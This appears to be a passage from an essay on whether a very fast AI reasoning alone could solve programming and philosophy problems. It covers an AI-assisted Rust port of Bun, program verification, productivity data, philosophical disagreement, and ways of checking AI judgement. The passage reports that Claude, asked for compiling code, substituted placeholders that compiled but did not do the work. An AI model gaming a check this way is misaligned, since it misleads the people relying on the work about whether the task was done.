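An existing program is an ideal specification because the AI can use it to find out almost anything about what the replacement should do. If the AI isn't sure how Bun should handle an odd file name, it can run the old version and see, which still counts as thought alone. A written specification may not mention odd file names.

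Even so, the port introduced 19 known bugs, which the team has since fixed. Many came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, programmers often check that some condition holds. In Zig, Bun's check always ran, but the Rust equivalent is left out of the version that users get. One of these checks also added a file to a list, so in that version the file was never added, and the test suite missed the bug.

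When an old program is used as the specification for a new one, its mistakes also become part of the specification. The Rust version of Bun copied an error in which the original counted one place too far in a list. An AI can reproduce such behaviour perfectly without knowing whether anyone wanted it.

Instructions in words were less reliable. When Sumner asked for code that would compile (translate into a form the computer can run), Claude began replacing faulty functions with placeholders that compiled but didn't do what the functions were meant to do. He had to tell the copies of Claude reviewing the code to reject such workarounds.

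### Proving that a program does what it should

Tests can miss mistakes, as they did with Bun, so a proof would be better for something like an insulin pump. Rice's theorem, from 1951, doesn't rule out such a proof for a particular program. It shows that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether the program has a given property. This holds for any property of what programs do, as opposed to how their code looks, that some programs have and others lack.

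For example, suppose an algorithm could tell whether any given pump program ever gives a dose above the maximum. To find out whether some other program stops, we could write a pump program that runs it to the end and then gives a dose above the maximum. The pump program would give an overdose exactly when the other program stops, so the algorithm would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

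People can verify a program without an algorithm that works for every program. The pump's engineers need a proof for only one program, and they can write that program so that the proof is easy. Suppose only one short piece of code can drive the motor, and it caps the dose at the maximum. The proof then has to show that this code enforces the cap and that nothing else can drive the motor. It doesn't have to cover what the rest of the program calculates.

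Another way around Rice's theorem is to reject some good programs along with the bad ones. Rust's compiler, for example, rejects any code it can't show to be free of certain memory errors. Programmers can mark a section as "unsafe" and take responsibility for it themselves. They had done so for about 4% of Bun's Rust code by July.

People had verified substantial programs long before the AI results of 2026. In 2009 a team in Australia completed a proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, with about 8,700 lines of C. The proof took around 20 person-years. A mind working a million times faster could do the same work in about two and a half minutes. Verification also seems to prevent real bugs. In a 2011 study, researchers tested C compilers with random programs and found that all the unverified ones sometimes produced wrong code. After about six years of processor time, they had found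 no such errors in the verified part of the CompCert compiler.

Proving that code meets its specification is probably the part of programming that best fits the argument that mathematics, programming and philosophy need only thought. The specification, the code and the rules of the language are all available, and a proof checker can confirm the proof.

A program can be proved to meet its specification and still be wrong, because the specification may leave something out. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always outputs an empty list meets it, and a proof checker would accept a proof of this. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. An AI could find many such gaps by thought alone, by looking for absurd programs that meet a draft specification.

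Proofs also rely on assumptions about everything around the program. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in three verified systems for networks of computers, mostly where verified code met unverified code. The following year, researchers revealed Spectre, a way of stealing secrets from ordinary processors by measuring how long operations take. The proofs about seL4 hadn't covered timing. A smarter AI might have worked out the danger, but only with an accurate description of the processor's design.

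### Finding out what people want

In his 1986 essay *No Silver Bullet*, the computer scientist Fred Brooks divided the difficulties of programming into two kinds. Accidental difficulties come from the tools, such as an awkward programming language or a slow computer. Essential difficulties come from the problem itself, and include deciding exactly what to build and designing how the parts fit together. Brooks thought deciding what to build was the hardest part.

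Brooks argued that better tools could make programmers ten times as productive only if accidental difficulties took up more than nine-tenths of their time, which he doubted. The arithmetic is the same as in the speed-up formula. The Bun port is an example of work that was mostly accidental, because the old program had already settled nearly all the essential questions. Sumner estimated that the work went about 33 times faster.

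But Brooks's distinction doesn't quite separate what an AI can work out from what it has to ask, because some essential difficulties can be solved by thinking. One is designing how the parts of a program fit together, which a smarter and faster AI could do better and more quickly. An AI limited to thought gets stuck only where the specification depends on something it hasn't been told.

The pump's low-battery behaviour is a case like this. The AI could study accident reports, medical guidelines and complaints about older pumps, and work out that a louder alarm shortens the battery's running time. It could let users choose between loudness and running time in a settings menu, but it would still have to pick a default. If the published material doesn't show what patients would prefer, the AI can only guess. Brooks also thought that clients usually can't specify everything they want until they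 have tried a version of the product. If so, there may be no preference yet for the AI to infer.

### Why more code has not meant as much more software

AI has already led programmers to write much more code, which provides some evidence about what slows the rest of their work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers. They measured coding activity by commits, which are saved sets of changes. Tools that complete lines of code raised commits by 40%. The total increase was 140% with agents that work alongside the developer and 180% with agents that work on their own.

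Releases, the finished versions that users can install, rose far less. MIT Sloan reports 30% more releases and 50% more projects. LeadDev, a trade publication, reports 20% more releases.

Applying the speed-up formula to the increases of 180% and 30% suggests, very roughly, that 64% of the work behind a release had not become faster. If so, even instant coding would raise releases by only about 56%. But the formula can't be used to identify the slow work.

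Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human bottlenecks. They estimate that AI is a poor substitute for human effort in producing software. If AI became 10% cheaper relative to human effort, producers would raise the ratio of AI to human work by only about 2.5%. This fits Brooks's view, since people may be busy deciding what to build. But they may also be reviewing code or combining it with other people's, and a better AI could take over much of that.

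Part of the gap may come from the measurements. According to LeadDev, the most independent agents increased lines of code by 741%, but pull requests (proposals to add a set of changes to a project) by only 65%. Perhaps AI writes longer code for the same job, or saves its work more often. If so, the amount of useful work rose by less than 180%, and the gap is smaller than it appears. Counting releases can also understate progress, because a team that releases a new version every month will still have twelve releases a year if each contains twice as many improvements.

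Timing could also contribute to the gap, because projects started with the newest tools may not have been released yet when the researchers collected their data. If timing is the main reason, the gap should shrink as those projects finish.

People may also have little need for more software. In four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use. Faster programming doesn't give people more time to use apps. But limited demand would better explain why the new apps had few users than why developers released so few of them, unless developers foresaw the lack of interest.

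The bottleneck explanation is plausible, and the app figures suggest that demand matters too. But the data don't show how much of the human work consists of finding out what people want, which is the part an AI limited to thought could not take over.

### A fast mind with a slow computer

A very fast AI would also have to wait for its computer. Jacob Cannell described this problem in a thought experiment about an artificial brain that runs a million times faster than a human one and programs on an ordinary computer. To this mind, a processor that performs a billion steps a second seems to perform only a thousand. The screen would have to show 60 million pictures a second to look as smooth as ours do to us. Compiling a program for one minute feels like 1.9 years, and it may fail because of a missing semicolon.

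Cannell concluded that such a mind should avoid programming and engineering and choose work that needs hardly any computing, such as writing. At one book per subjective year, it would finish a book about every 30 seconds.

Compiling only delays the result, as a long computer search does in mathematics, and the delay depends on how often the mind has to compile. Suppose again that the pump's software takes a human 99 days of thinking, plus some number of one-minute rounds of compiling and testing on a software model of the pump.

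| Rounds | Total time for the fast mind | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.6 seconds | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 1 minute 9 seconds | 125,000 |
| 10 | 10 minutes | 14,000 |
| 100 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 1,400 |

Even a single round of compiling and testing takes away most of the AI's speed advantage. Checking also slows pure mathematics, since the quickest check of the Riemann proof, at three and a quarter minutes, would last about six subjective years for the AI. But programming should speed up less than pure mathematics, because programmers usually compile and test many times, while a finished proof may need only one check.

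The Bun port shows a mild version of the problem. At its peak, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, a rate that would produce the whole million-line change in 13 hours. The other ten days or so went on reviewing, correcting, compiling and testing. Sumner had to ban the copies of Claude from running slow commands, and a single slow search could freeze the disk for minutes.

The fast mind could reduce the waiting by working on a hundred separate parts of a project and compiling them together, though it might have forgotten what it was doing by the time the results arrived. It could also write a compiler that splits compilation among many processors. If this took 100,000 subjective years of thinking, only about five weeks would pass outside, but the new compiler would also need testing.

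A better option might be to compile less often. Human programmers run unfinished code partly because it is quicker than working out what the code will do. For a much faster AI, working it out is often quicker. It could reason through each line and write a proof before compiling, and perhaps compile only once or twice instead of a hundred times.

If the mind runs on the same kind of chips as its compiler, it could also run the compiler on some of its own chips. It would then think more slowly but finish sooner, as long as the compiler could make use of them.

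## Whether philosophical problems have answers that thought can reach

Philosophers have argued about free will, the mind and the basis of morality for more than two thousand years and still disagree. Mathematicians disagree about open problems too, but a proof usually ends the argument. An AI could settle philosophical problems by thought alone only if something could end the arguments about them too, so it matters why philosophers have agreed on so little.

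Chalmers (2014) compares two famous lists of problems in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* David Hilbert published 23 mathematical problems in 1900, and by 2014 mathematicians had clearly solved about ten and partly solved another seven. Bertrand Russell's 1912 book *The Problems of Philosophy* covered questions such as whether physical objects exist independently of our perceptions. Philosophers have not reached universal agreement on any of Russell's problems, and have come close on almost none. The difference has since grown, because in 2026 mathematicians and AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, which was part of Hilbert's eighth problem.

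A large survey shows how divided philosophers are. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports the answers of the 1,785 philosophers who completed it in 2020, out of 7,685 invited. The percentages below include everyone who accepted or leaned towards an answer, and people could choose more than one.

| Question | Most popular answer | Main alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Is there an external world that we can know about? | Yes, 80% | The world is mental, 7%; we can't know, 5% |
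| Does God exist? | No, 67% | Yes, 19% |
| Is moral realism true? | Yes, 62% | No, 26% |
| Do people have free will? | Yes, and it is compatible with determinism, 59% | Yes, but it is incompatible with determinism, 19%; no, 11% |
| Is the mind physical? | Yes, 52% | No, 32% |
| What is ethics mainly about? | Character, 37% | Duties, 32%; consequences, 31% |

A single survey exaggerates the contrast with mathematics, since philosophers are mostly asked about open questions. Mathematicians might also disagree about an open question such as the Riemann hypothesis. Changes over time are better evidence. Between the 2009 and 2020 surveys, the largest swing at comparable departments was 7.5 percentage points, on a technical question about knowledge claims. Among the philosophers who answered both surveys, most swings were below two points. Bourget and Chalmers think this supports the impression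 that philosophers rarely change their minds, though switches in opposite directions would cancel out.

Chalmers traces the disagreement to premises that opponents can easily deny. Suppose someone argues that a death is equally bad whenever it happens, so the government has no reason to favour its dying patient over the person the waste store would kill in two hundred years. An opponent who thinks we owe more to people alive now can reject the premise without contradicting any axiom or observation. The two sides then still disagree, though more carefully. How much a far better thinker could help depends on why such premises are so easy to deny.

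### Whether philosophers are slowly succeeding

Perhaps philosophy is just hard, and people are making progress. Stoljar argues in *Is there Progress in Philosophy?* that philosophers have already solved some of their most famous problems, as they were originally posed.

René Descartes, for example, argued that the mind can't be material. He took matter to be nothing but extension in space, which geometry describes completely, and he believed he understood extension and thought well enough to see that they were different. Later scientists and philosophers concluded that matter is something that fills space, and that we don't yet know what that something is. Descartes's argument no longer works because he didn't understand matter as well as he believed.

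David Hume argued that it is never rational to conclude that all emeralds are green from the fact that every emerald seen so far has been green. The conclusion doesn't follow logically, since the next emerald could be blue. But Hume assumed that a rational conclusion must follow with certainty, and almost all philosophers now reject that assumption.

People still argue about how the mind relates to the brain. Stoljar replies that this is a new question on an old topic. A historian who explains the Second World War by the First has made progress, even though someone can now ask what caused the First. *Is There Progress in Philosophy? The Case for Taking History Seriously*, a critical response to Stoljar, argues that some controversies about the mind have hardly changed since the 17th century.

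Stoljar's examples are good evidence that philosophers can permanently discard a bad argument, but weaker evidence that they can agree on a positive answer, because rejecting Descartes's argument doesn't establish that the mind is material.

Timothy Williamson is also optimistic. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Philosophical Methodology* (2025), he regards philosophy as a fairly ordinary discipline, with standard goals and methods and a reasonable expectation of success. If he is right, an AI that did 2,700 years of philosophy in a day should make a lot of progress. *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) describes an oddity of the profession. Philosophers divide big questions into small technical ones, as scientists do, but many of them doubt that anyone should accept a philosophical answer on an expert's word. An AI that had worked through every argument itself would also avoid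 this problem, because it wouldn't have to rely on other experts.

### Whether people lack the right concepts

In *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?* (1989), McGinn blamed some of philosophy's failures on cognitive closure, the inability of a kind of mind to form the concepts that a solution requires. A monkey, for example, presumably can't form the concept of an electron, even though electrons are real.

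A mind can understand a question and still be unable to grasp the answer. McGinn imagines a mind whose every idea is a copy of something it has perceived. It could notice that the pressure of a gas at fixed volume rises with its temperature, and wonder why. But it could never think of molecules, so it could never grasp the explanation.

He believes people are in this position with consciousness. Some property of the brain explains it, but looking inward reveals our experiences without showing how they depend on the brain. Studying the brain from outside leads only to concepts that explain what we observe there, and none of those concepts is about experience.

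If McGinn is right, neither speed nor a large increase in general intelligence would help. In a footnote he predicts that our descendants will remain stumped, however large their frontal lobes, as long as they form their concepts in the same way. A mind that could think about consciousness as we think about numbers, without relying on perception or introspection, might solve the problem easily. He left open whether such a mind is possible. An AI that learned its concepts from human writing might well have the same limitation as humans.

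Vlerick and Boudry (2017) reply in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* that McGinn confuses being unable to state the true theory with being unable to find it intuitive, and that his arguments support only the latter. People might one day have a correct theory of consciousness that never feels like an explanation.

Peter van Inwagen has a simpler argument for pessimism, which Chalmers discusses. Van Inwagen argues that humans are probably below the level of intelligence philosophy requires, since they are clearly not far above it and it would be a coincidence if they were just at it. Chalmers answers that humans do seem to be just at the level needed for a huge range of scientific and mathematical problems, which they solve with great effort over centuries. Philosophy may or may not be in that range. On van Inwagen's view, unlike McGinn's, a more intelligent AI with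 human concepts could succeed.

### Whether the disputes are about words

Suppose two people argue about whether anyone has free will. The first means the ability to do what one wants, and the second means being the ultimate source of one's choices. They could agree completely about what people can do and still seem to disagree.

The paper *Verbal Disputes*, also by Chalmers, proposes a test. The two stop using the disputed term and see whether they can still find a disagreement that, if settled, would help settle the original dispute. If they can't, the dispute was probably verbal. Here they might agree that people can do what they want but are not the ultimate source of their choices. They might still disagree about whether people must be that source to deserve blame or need only be able to do what they want, and that disagreement is not just about the words "free will".

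An AI could apply this test to every published dispute in philosophy very quickly. It might find that philosophers agree more than the survey suggests. It would have trouble where an author was vague, because it couldn't ask what the author meant.

The two people can also repeat the test only so many times. After banning "free will" and then "deserve", they may reach a term such as "ought" that nobody can replace with anything more basic. Rudolf Carnap thought many of philosophy's central disputes were verbal, including the one about mind and body. In *Verbal Disputes and Philosophical Progress*, Chalmers believes more of them are substantive than Carnap did. If he is right, clearing up the language would remove some problems but leave many of the largest.

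### Whether philosophy is waiting for science

Some philosophical questions depend on facts that nobody has observed yet. For example, Einstein's theory of relativity is strong evidence against presentism, the view that only the present exists, because observers moving at different speeds disagree about which distant events are happening now. A philosopher in 1800 could not have known this, however long they thought.

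Chalmers holds that someone who knew all the fundamental facts about nature, and reasoned perfectly, could work out every other truth, including the philosophical ones. On this view, an AI limited to thought might fail because it lacked some of those facts. But the view is itself a disputed philosophical claim, and new facts rarely end a philosophical dispute on their own. For example, defenders of presentism have revised it to fit relativity, and 18% of the philosophers who answered a 2020 survey question about it still favoured it.

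### Whether reason can settle basic values

In the introduction to his 1983 *Philosophical Papers*, David Lewis wrote that philosophical intuitions are simply opinions. Philosophers try to fit their opinions into a stable system, but more than one system may survive every objection, so each person has to settle on one. Lewis still thought there was a truth about which system was right, but careful reasoning might not reveal it.

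This possibility matters most in ethics. Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or feels about them. Anti-realists deny this, though many think moral claims can be true in a way that depends on people's attitudes.

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues that realists can't explain how people would know moral truths that are independent of what we value. Evolution has strongly influced what people value, for example by making them care about their children. If this influence had nothing to do with these truths, it would be a remarkable coincidence for our values to match them. Realists could instead say that evolution favoured ancestors who recognised moral truths. But a simpler explanation is that parents who cared about their children had more surviving descendants, whether or not caring was right. Anti-realists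 avoid the problem because, on their view, our values help to determine what is valuable.

Realists often reply that the same argument would apply to reasons for belief, as the discussion notes *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) set out. Evolution shaped our judgements about those reasons too, yet few people think that what the evidence supports depends on our attitudes. Realists also deny that every possible set of values was equally likely to be true. They think we have good reason to believe that pointless agony is bad, so it is no great coincidence if evolution gave us that belief.

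Anti-realists object that this relies on our moral beliefs to justify those same beliefs. Realists answer that we can't check our eyesight without relying on perception either.

Both positions have a problem. A perfectly consistent Caligula might value torturing people above everything else and have made no factual mistake. An anti-realist like Street has to accept that he isn't mistaken by his own standards, although everyone else has good reason to stop him. Realists can say that he is simply wrong, but they have to explain how anyone could know this if he can answer every argument. The survey's 62% majority for realism does not settle the matter, because philosophers share much of their evolutionary history and training.

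For the government's choice between the patient and the future victim, the implications differ:

- If realism is true and careful reasoning leads towards moral truth, a better reasoner should eventually find the right choice.
- If realism is true but the AI starts from mistaken intuitions, it may end up perfectly consistent and still wrong.
- If anti-realism is true, the AI could work out what each official's values imply, and might discover that the officials agree. If their values differ at the deepest level, there may be no further fact for it to find.

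In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog guesses about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions. One worry in the essay is that an ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian might be equally good philosophers and never agree. In that case, Bostrom's condition that ethics be a cognitive pursuit would hold only in part.

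### A proof that plausible principles conflict

Population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people, shows how far proof can go in philosophy. Gustaf Arrhenius has proved six theorems in this field, each showing that a set of plausible principles cannot all be true. Thomas's *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems* gives short versions of the proofs, including one that takes only three steps.

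Suppose we can measure how well someone's life goes. At 0 a life is neither good nor bad for the person living it, at 1, 2 or 3 it is barely worth living, and at 100 it is excellent. The proof uses three principles:

- **Egalitarian Dominance:** if two populations are the same size, and everyone within each is equally well off, the one with the higher level is better.
- **Dominance Addition:** making everyone better off and also adding people with lives worth living gives an outcome at least as good as the original.
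- **Inequality Aversion:** if some people are very well off and enough others are badly off, it would be at least as good for everyone to be at a given level in between. The number of badly off people needed can be as large as one likes.

Now start with ten billion people at level 100.

1. Raise them all to 101 and add a huge number of people at level 1. By Dominance Addition, this is at least as good as the start.
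2. Put everyone at level 2 instead. By Inequality Aversion, this is at least as good again, provided the added group was large enough. If only total welfare mattered, 990 billion would do, because each of them gains 1 while each of the original ten billion loses 99.
3. Raise everyone from 2 to 3. By Egalitarian Dominance, this is better.

So if 990 billion people are added, a trillion lives barely worth living are better than ten billion excellent ones. Derek Parfit called this kind of result the Repugnant Conclusion, and many people find it unbelievable.

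The proof doesn't show which premise is false. Some philosophers reject Dominance Addition, because they think adding barely good lives can make the world worse. Others reject Inequality Aversion, because they think no number of tiny gains can make up for the loss of excellent lives. This second view is harder to believe if an excellent life is connected to a barely good one by small steps, each worth about as much as a gram of chocolate. Some philosophers doubt that such steps exist. One could also deny that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A must be at least as good as C.

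Another option is to accept the conclusion. But Arrhenius (2011) points out in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* that anyone who does so because they judge populations by total welfare must also accept something worse. On that view, a population with any number of lives full of terrible suffering is better than a population of excellent lives, if it also includes enough lives barely worth living. The theorem in that paper uses principles that are even harder to reject. Thomas found a mistake in its proof but showed that the same principles still lead to a slightly weaker version of the unwelcome result.

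An AI could find many more conflicts like these, and a proof checker could confirm them. It might also find reasons to distrust one of the intuitions. Bentham's Bulldog notes that people often misjudge the scale of a problem because they can't picture it, and nobody can picture a trillion lives. If this explains why the Repugnant Conclusion seems wrong, people should perhaps accept it. But someone who allowed for this bias and still found the conclusion unbelievable would have made no logical error, so the dispute may depend on which premises people start from.

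### What a complete theory of the brain would leave open

A complete theory of the brain would explain how people tell red from green, why they pull their hands away from a flame and say it hurts, and even why philosophers write papers about consciousness. Chalmers is known for arguing that it would still leave the hard problem unsolved. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Chalmers Again* (2019), he asks why performing all these functions comes with experience.

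Philosophers usually illustrate this with a zombie, a creature physically identical to a person but with no experience at all. If zombies are possible, the physical facts don't determine whether anyone is conscious, so consciousness is something beyond those facts. In *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism*, Chalmers examines arguments of this general form, which start from what physical knowledge can't tell us about consciousness and infer that consciousness is not wholly physical.

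Many physicalists accept the gap in our knowledge but reject the inference. In *The Phenomenal Concept Strategy*, Carruthers and Veillet defend the reply that the gap comes from the way we think about experience. We recognise pain by how it feels, not by its role in the brain, so no description of the brain will ever seem to guarantee that someone is in pain, even if pain is a brain process. Similarly, a complete map of a town doesn't show a lost visitor where they are, even though it includes every place.

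In the 2020 survey, 62% of those who answered thought there was a hard problem and 30% thought there wasn't. 37% found zombies conceivable but impossible, 24% thought them possible, and 16% thought them inconceivable.

More brain research might not settle this, because both sides can expect the same behaviour and brain activity. A better thinker could still make progress, perhaps by finding a hidden contradiction in the idea of a zombie, which would refute the argument, or by showing that no account of our concepts could explain the gap. If McGinn is right, it would first need concepts that people don't have. If understanding experience requires having experiences, as Bentham's Bulldog suggests it might, an AI that wasn't conscious could be at a disadvantage however well it reasoned.

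The answer could affect how people should treat animals. In the survey, 65% accepted that some fish are conscious, but only 35% said the same about flies. Someone who knew everything about a fly's brain might still not know whether the fly could suffer.

### What would count as explaining knowledge

For some problems it isn't clear what would count as success. One standard account held that knowledge is justified true belief, meaning that a person knows something if they believe it, have good reason to, and are right. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published a three-page paper with two counterexamples.

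For another example, suppose the insulin pump's screen froze yesterday at a blood sugar reading of 6.2. Today the patient looks at the screen and believes it, and their blood sugar happens to be 6.2 again. They have a justified true belief, but most people would say they don't know their blood sugar, because they were right by luck.

One repair is to require that the belief not depend on a false assumption. The patient falsely assumed that the screen was working, so the new definition gives the right answer. But suppose that 99 of the hundred pumps in a ward have frozen screens, and the patient happens to pick up the one that works. The patient makes no false assumption about that screen, yet people disagree about whether the patient knows the reading. Philosophers have spent decades proposing definitions and finding counterexamples to them.

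Chalmers mentions Gettier's result as one of the few on which philosophers have largely converged. But in the 2020 survey, 24% of those who answered the question still accepted or leaned towards the view that knowledge is justified true belief. Another 32% preferred a different analysis, and 31% thought knowledge had no analysis.

If success means finding a definition that fits everyone's judgements, an AI could quickly test millions of definitions against the published cases. It would fail if the judgements conflict, as they seem to about the ward, or if the word has no precise meaning. To find out how most people use the word, it would also have to ask them, which it couldn't do by thought alone. Williamson argues that knowledge is more basic than belief and justification, so nobody should expect to define it in terms of them. If he is right, the AI could succeed by showing why every definition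 fails.

Philosophers could also choose a definition to suit a purpose. For example, a hospital might let nurses adjust a dose only when they know the patient's blood sugar. It could count nurses as knowing it only after they check the reading on a second device. The AI could use existing records to work out how many mistakes this would prevent, but the hospital would still have to decide how much delay to accept in return.

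## How an AI's answer in philosophy could be checked

Suppose an AI thinks about the government's choice for 2,700 subjective years and concludes that the government should treat the dying patient. That conclusion may be right, if the question has a right answer. But the officials need a reason to believe it, and philosophy has no equivalent of the checks people use in mathematics and programming.

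| Field | Available checks | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | A proof checker | Whether the formal statement means what they think it means, and whether to accept the axioms |
| Programming | Tests, or a proof that the code meets its specification | Whether the specification describes what they want |
| Philosophy | Argument, intuition and agreement | Whether the premises are true, and often what would count as an answer |

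A proof checker such as Lean could check whether a philosophical conclusion follows from its premises. Suppose the AI argues that a government may spend money only on people it has duties to, and that it has no duties to people who don't exist yet. Lean could confirm that these premises rule out paying to seal a waste store for the sake of future people. But an official who thinks governments do have duties to future people would reject the second premise, and no program could show that she was wrong.

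People could accept a proof of the Riemann hypothesis without reading it because hardly anyone doubts the axioms. They could accept a very long philosophical argument the same way if it had a few short premises that everyone believed. Philosophers rarely have such premises for a controversial conclusion, so the officials would need some other reason to trust the AI.

### Whether anyone knows what correct philosophy is

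In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, Wei Dai (2019) describes philosophy as what people do when they have no established method for answering a question. A mathematical proof ends a debate, perhaps after a few rounds of finding and fixing mistakes, but someone can always offer another counterargument in philosophy, and there may be no fixed number of rounds that is enough.

Dai compares this to a type of computer described by Jürgen Schmidhuber, which can change what it has already printed. It solves a problem if it eventually stops changing its answer and the last answer is right, but it never signals that it has finished. For example, a program could print "Goldbach's conjecture is true", test even numbers forever, and change "true" to "false" if it found a counterexample. Its final answer is certain to be correct, but somebody who sees "true" on the screen can't tell whether that answer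 is final. Similarly, philosophers may already have the right answer to some old question, but they can't rule out that a later argument will change their minds.

This also makes it hard to train an AI to do philosophy. Dai divides philosophical reasoning into proposing arguments, judging them, and gradually changing how one does both. A company could train a model to judge arguments as philosophers do, then have it search for arguments it rates highly. But the gradual change happens mostly inside philosophers' heads, so most of it never gets into training data. A model that judged arguments exactly as the philosophers of 1900 did would lack whatever led later philosophers to judge them differently.

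Bentham's Bulldog is more optimistic, because people already know many things they can't verify. For example, they know that stars too far away to see still exist, and that the universe didn't appear five minutes ago complete with false memories. People gained some philosophical ability as a by-product of evolving general intelligence, even though getting such questions right gave no evolutionary advantage. AI companies can aim for philosophical ability directly, so they should be able to produce at least as much of it.

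This is a good argument that an AI could have philosophical knowledge, but it doesn't explain how people would recognise that knowledge. Almost everyone already agrees about the distant stars. The essay also presents the answer to Sleeping Beauty as known, though philosophers are divided on this probability puzzle. If the essay's author marked an AI on the puzzle, the AI would get credit for agreeing with the author, and another philosopher might mark the same answer wrong.

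Philosophy may also have no single correct method. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, suspects that some philosophy, especially ethics, depends on habits of thought particular to humans. Intelligent aliens might well do science much as we do but extend a concept such as honesty to unfamiliar cases differently. He therefore wants AIs to do the kind of philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection, whether or not it is correct in some absolute sense. He expects sufficiently advanced AIs to be capable of this and worries more about whether they will do it when it matters.

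People could partly test whether an AI can do human-like philosophy by giving a group of philosophers a new question and a year to think about it without AI, then checking whether the AI had correctly predicted their conclusions. A good prediction would show that the AI understood how these philosophers think, but not that they think well. A different group might also reach different conclusions.

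### Training on fields that have a checker

Bentham's Bulldog considers it possible but not obvious that an AI good enough at checkable subjects would also be good at philosophy, and describes a more deliberate version of this approach by the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would train several AIs with different rules for forming beliefs. One rule might give more weight to intuitions about particular cases, and another to simple general principles. The developers would compare the AIs on mathematics, science and forecasting, where people can check the answers, and then ask the most accurate one about philosophy.

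But the best rules may depend on the subject. Suppose the AI that prefers simple theories makes the best forecasts. One of the simplest theories in ethics is that only total welfare matters, which leads to the Repugnant Conclusion. The AI's good forecasts would give people little reason to accept that conclusion. The essay admits that ethics may require the right starting intuitions, and an AI might succeed in other fields without having them.

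The plan would be more promising if Timothy Williamson were right that philosophy is a fairly ordinary discipline. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, a blog post from April 2026, argues that if philosophy's methods are much like those of other sciences, an AI that can do the other sciences should be able to do philosophy. Its author still thinks Dai is more likely to be right. A commenter asks why, if philosophy is so ordinary, nobody has written down even a rough version of its rules of reasoning, comparable to logic and set theory for mathematics.

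So far, skill in fields where a program can check the answers doesn't seem to carry over automatically to other fields. Bentham's Bulldog rates current models as better at philosophy than most undergraduates but worse than PhD students, though this is only one person's impression. Researchers have measured performance more carefully on other work that no program can check.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Experienced researchers had scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs whose scores differed by at least two points and were ones the researchers felt confident in. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did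 about as well as chance, although both were among the best models on more general tests. Almost every model scored close enough to 50% that guessing could explain its score.

Even the 60% could be luck. Random guessing would get at least 55 of the 92 pairs right about 4% of the time, and if ten models guessed, at least one would do that well about a third of the time. A reader of *TASTE* also objected that the researchers seemed to have spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that the model wrote very little and couldn't search the web. The researchers and the model might both have judged better with more effort.

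Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported an average score of 65% for the leading models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of standard tests. So models with similar test results can score very differently on work that a person has to judge.

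Neither experiment involved philosophy. Judging a research proposal requires predicting which experiments will succeed, and someone can later run them to check. Carlsmith notes that philosophers never get that kind of feedback. The results are therefore good evidence against assuming that skill always carries over from checkable fields, but weak evidence about how good these models are at philosophy. Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, an interview with Dai, also discusses whether AIs' philosophical judgement will inevitably lag behind their ability in mathematics and coding.

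### Having AIs judge and debate one another

Many people who could never have written Derek Parfit's books can see that they are very good philosophy. If people can generally recognise better work than they can produce, they could start what Bentham's Bulldog calls an escalating ladder. Human philosophers would mark the work of one generation of AIs, and training on those marks would make the AIs somewhat better at philosophy than the humans who marked them. Those AIs would then mark the next generation's work, and so on. The markers are supposed to reward good reasoning, whether or not they agree with the conclusion.

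The safety researchers' scores show how hard the first step might be. Before they discussed the proposals, they agreed only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% after Baig and colleagues had them talk and kept only the confident judgements, and to 77% in the final set, which excluded close calls. Philosophers could select cases in the same way, but they would leave out the questions on which they disagree, which include most of the important ones.

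If the markers' mistakes were random, they would slow the AIs' improvement but not stop it. Suppose each round has two candidates, and the AIs improve by one step if the marker picks the better one and get worse by one step otherwise. After 100 rounds, the AIs would have improved by an average of 54 steps with a marker who is right 77% of the time, and by 20 with one who is right 60% of the time.

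A consistent bias would be worse, because each generation could pass it on to the next. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work. If AI markers favoured arguments that resembled their own, later generations might get ever higher marks without getting better at philosophy. The models also tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts. Developers could make an AI write ten arguments instead of one, but this would help only if it could tell which was best.

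Another proposal is for two AIs to argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. This works well in mathematics, because the judge doesn't need to understand the whole argument. If one AI presents a proof with a thousand steps, the other can point to a single faulty step, and the judge can check that one.

In philosophy, the faulty step may be a premise that the judge cannot check, such as the claim that a death is equally bad whenever it happens. A debate about the government's choice would usefully show the officials exactly which premises they disagree about. But to choose a winner, they would have to rely on the intuitions they started with or ask for another round of debate.

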